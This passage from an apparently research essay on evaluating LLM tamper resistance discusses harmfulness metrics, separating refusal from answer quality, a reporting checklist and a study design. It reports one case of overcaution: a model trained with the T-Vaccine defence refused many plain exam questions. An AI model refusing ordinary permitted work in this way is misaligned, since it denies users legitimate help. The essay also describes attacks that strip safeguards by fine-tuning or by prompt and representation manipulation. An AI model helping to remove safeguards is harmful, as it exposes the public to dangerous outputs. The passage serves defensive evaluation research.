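The two runs of the combined defence scored 72 and 81. Both had a harmfulness of 20 after the attack, but the first had a harmfulness of 24 before it and the second had 32. The second run's higher harmfulness before the attack alone added 4 points to its resilience.

The harmfulness scores in the formula were also unreliable because they came from counting keywords. A refusal that contains the words "harmful", "illegal" and "address" scores 30, while a dangerous answer with none of the listed words scores 0. As the attack replaced refusals with compliance, some of the keywords disappeared and the measured harm fell. Akram and colleagues therefore decline to rank the defences by resilience and rely on the moderation score to assess content.

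### Separating willingness from ability

Even a good harmfulness score is roughly the product $wq$, the share of harmful requests that a model answers times the average quality of its answers. An invented model that answers 80% of requests with a quality of 0.5 scores 0.40, and so does one that answers 50% with a quality of 0.8. The second has kept far more of its refusals. The change in harmfulness splits exactly into two parts:

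$$w_1q_1 - w_0q_0 = \bar q\,(w_1 - w_0) + \bar w\,(q_1 - q_0),$$

where $\bar q$ and $\bar w$ are the averages of the values before and after the attack. The first part is the loss of refusals, and the second is the change in the quality of the answers. A defence that works only by making the model less competent will reduce the second part and leave the first alone.

Souly and colleagues faced the same problem when studying jailbreaks and separated the two effects by experiment. They gave jailbreak prompts to a model that was already willing to answer anything, so any drop in quality had to come from reduced ability. They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless requests, which a safety-trained model has no reason to refuse. In both cases, the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals tended to make the answers worse. Researchers could test a tampered model in much the same way by checking the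 quality of its answers to harmless questions of similar difficulty.

Separate scores can also reveal tamper resistance that other evidence leaves in doubt. TAR was less harmful in TamperBench, but this is hard to interpret because its general ability was also low. After malicious attacks, however, the TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model and between about 9% and 13% for the other defended models. Some of TAR's advantage therefore seems to come from refusals that survived the attacks, though an automated judge might have counted some evasive or confused answers as refusals.

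Reporting the parts separately takes almost no extra work, because the StrongREJECT rubric already scores refusal separately from the quality of the answer. Nguyen and colleagues reprint the judge's instructions, which include choosing the higher quality rating when in doubt. That instruction may push competent models' scores towards the top of the scale and make real differences in answer quality harder to see.

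### What to report

A report on a model's tamper resistance could keep it apart from baseline refusal strength by including six things.

1. **Refusal and over-refusal before tampering.** A model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate. XSTest, one of the benchmarks in TamperBench, checks for this with harmless prompts that look unsafe. Over-refusal can also spread to ordinary tasks. Hossain and colleagues found that a Llama model trained with the T-Vaccine defence refused many plain exam questions.
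2. **A curve of harm against cost for each type of attack,** with refusal and answer quality plotted separately. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that testing only harmful fine-tuning gives an incomplete picture, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations at much lower cost, without training it at all.
3. **General ability at every point on the curve.** One test may not be enough. When Hossain and colleagues compared scores before and after tampering, changes on a test of biology research skills were unrelated to changes on MMLU-Pro.
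4. **A ceiling.** The best choice is usually a version of the same model without the safeguard, put through the same attack. For a model with filtered training data, that means a version trained on unfiltered data.
5. **Several seeds,** with the spread between runs, the number of test questions and the standard error.
6. **Comparisons at a matched baseline.** Xiao and colleagues did this for unlearning by pairing saved models that had forgotten the same amount.

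Matching models on refusal is harder because many score 0% on ordinary benchmarks. Guo and colleagues' strengthened models all started at 0% but ended with very different scores. Harder prompts would help, as would a finer measure such as the probability a model assigns to a refusal, which can differ even between two models that never comply.

The worst curve and the general ability that goes with it are the parts of such a report that matter most for a release decision, while the baseline and the matched comparisons matter most for research on prediction.

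### A study that would test prediction

A good study would have two parts, because no single experiment can answer all three versions of the prediction question. Two versions concern differences between released models, and the third concerns the effect of extra refusal training.

The first part would compare released models from as many developers as possible. Each would have to comply with at most 10% of harmful requests at the start, so that openly compliant models couldn't create a correlation by themselves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation $r$ at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs about

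$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

models. For a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 29. A correlation of 0.3 would require about 85. TamperBench had at most seven undefended models that were both post-trained and safe enough at the start.

Twenty-nine models is a minimum, because the formula assumes independent models and precise measurements. Four sizes of Qwen3 share much of their training, so they provide less information than four unrelated models. Measurement error also weakens the observed correlation. If 80% of the variation in each score is real and the rest is noise, a true correlation of 0.5 will look like 0.4, and detecting it will take about 47 models. Using more prompts is an easy way to reduce the noise in the baseline. For a model that complies with 5% of requests, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points with 330 prompts and 0.5 with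 2,000.

The researchers would choose the main outcome before seeing any results. A suitable one is the amount of fine-tuning the most effective attack needs to remove a fixed share of a model's refusals without reducing its abilities beyond a set limit. For each of three types of attack, they could run 40 trials to find good settings, then repeat the best setting with five seeds. For 29 models, that makes 3,915 fine-tuning runs, fewer than the 6,720 in TamperBench.

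A correlation across the whole set could still reflect differences between developers. To check this, the researchers could leave out one developer's models at a time, fit the relationship on the rest, and predict how much effort recovery takes for the omitted models. Baseline strength would be useful only if these predictions were better than those based on size and general ability alone.

The second part would test whether additional refusal training makes safeguards harder to remove. Starting from several base models, the researchers would train copies that differ only in the share of refusal examples, keeping the total amount of training the same. They would train several copies with different seeds for each share, then run the same attacks on all of them and compare how much effort it took to remove the safeguards. If baseline refusal strength predicted resistance among the released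 models but extra refusal training did not change the copies' resistance, the correlation probably came from something else that developers do.

Finding no correlation across 29 models would not rule out a moderate one, because an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.37 to 0.37. Narrowing the interval to ±0.2 would take about 97 models.
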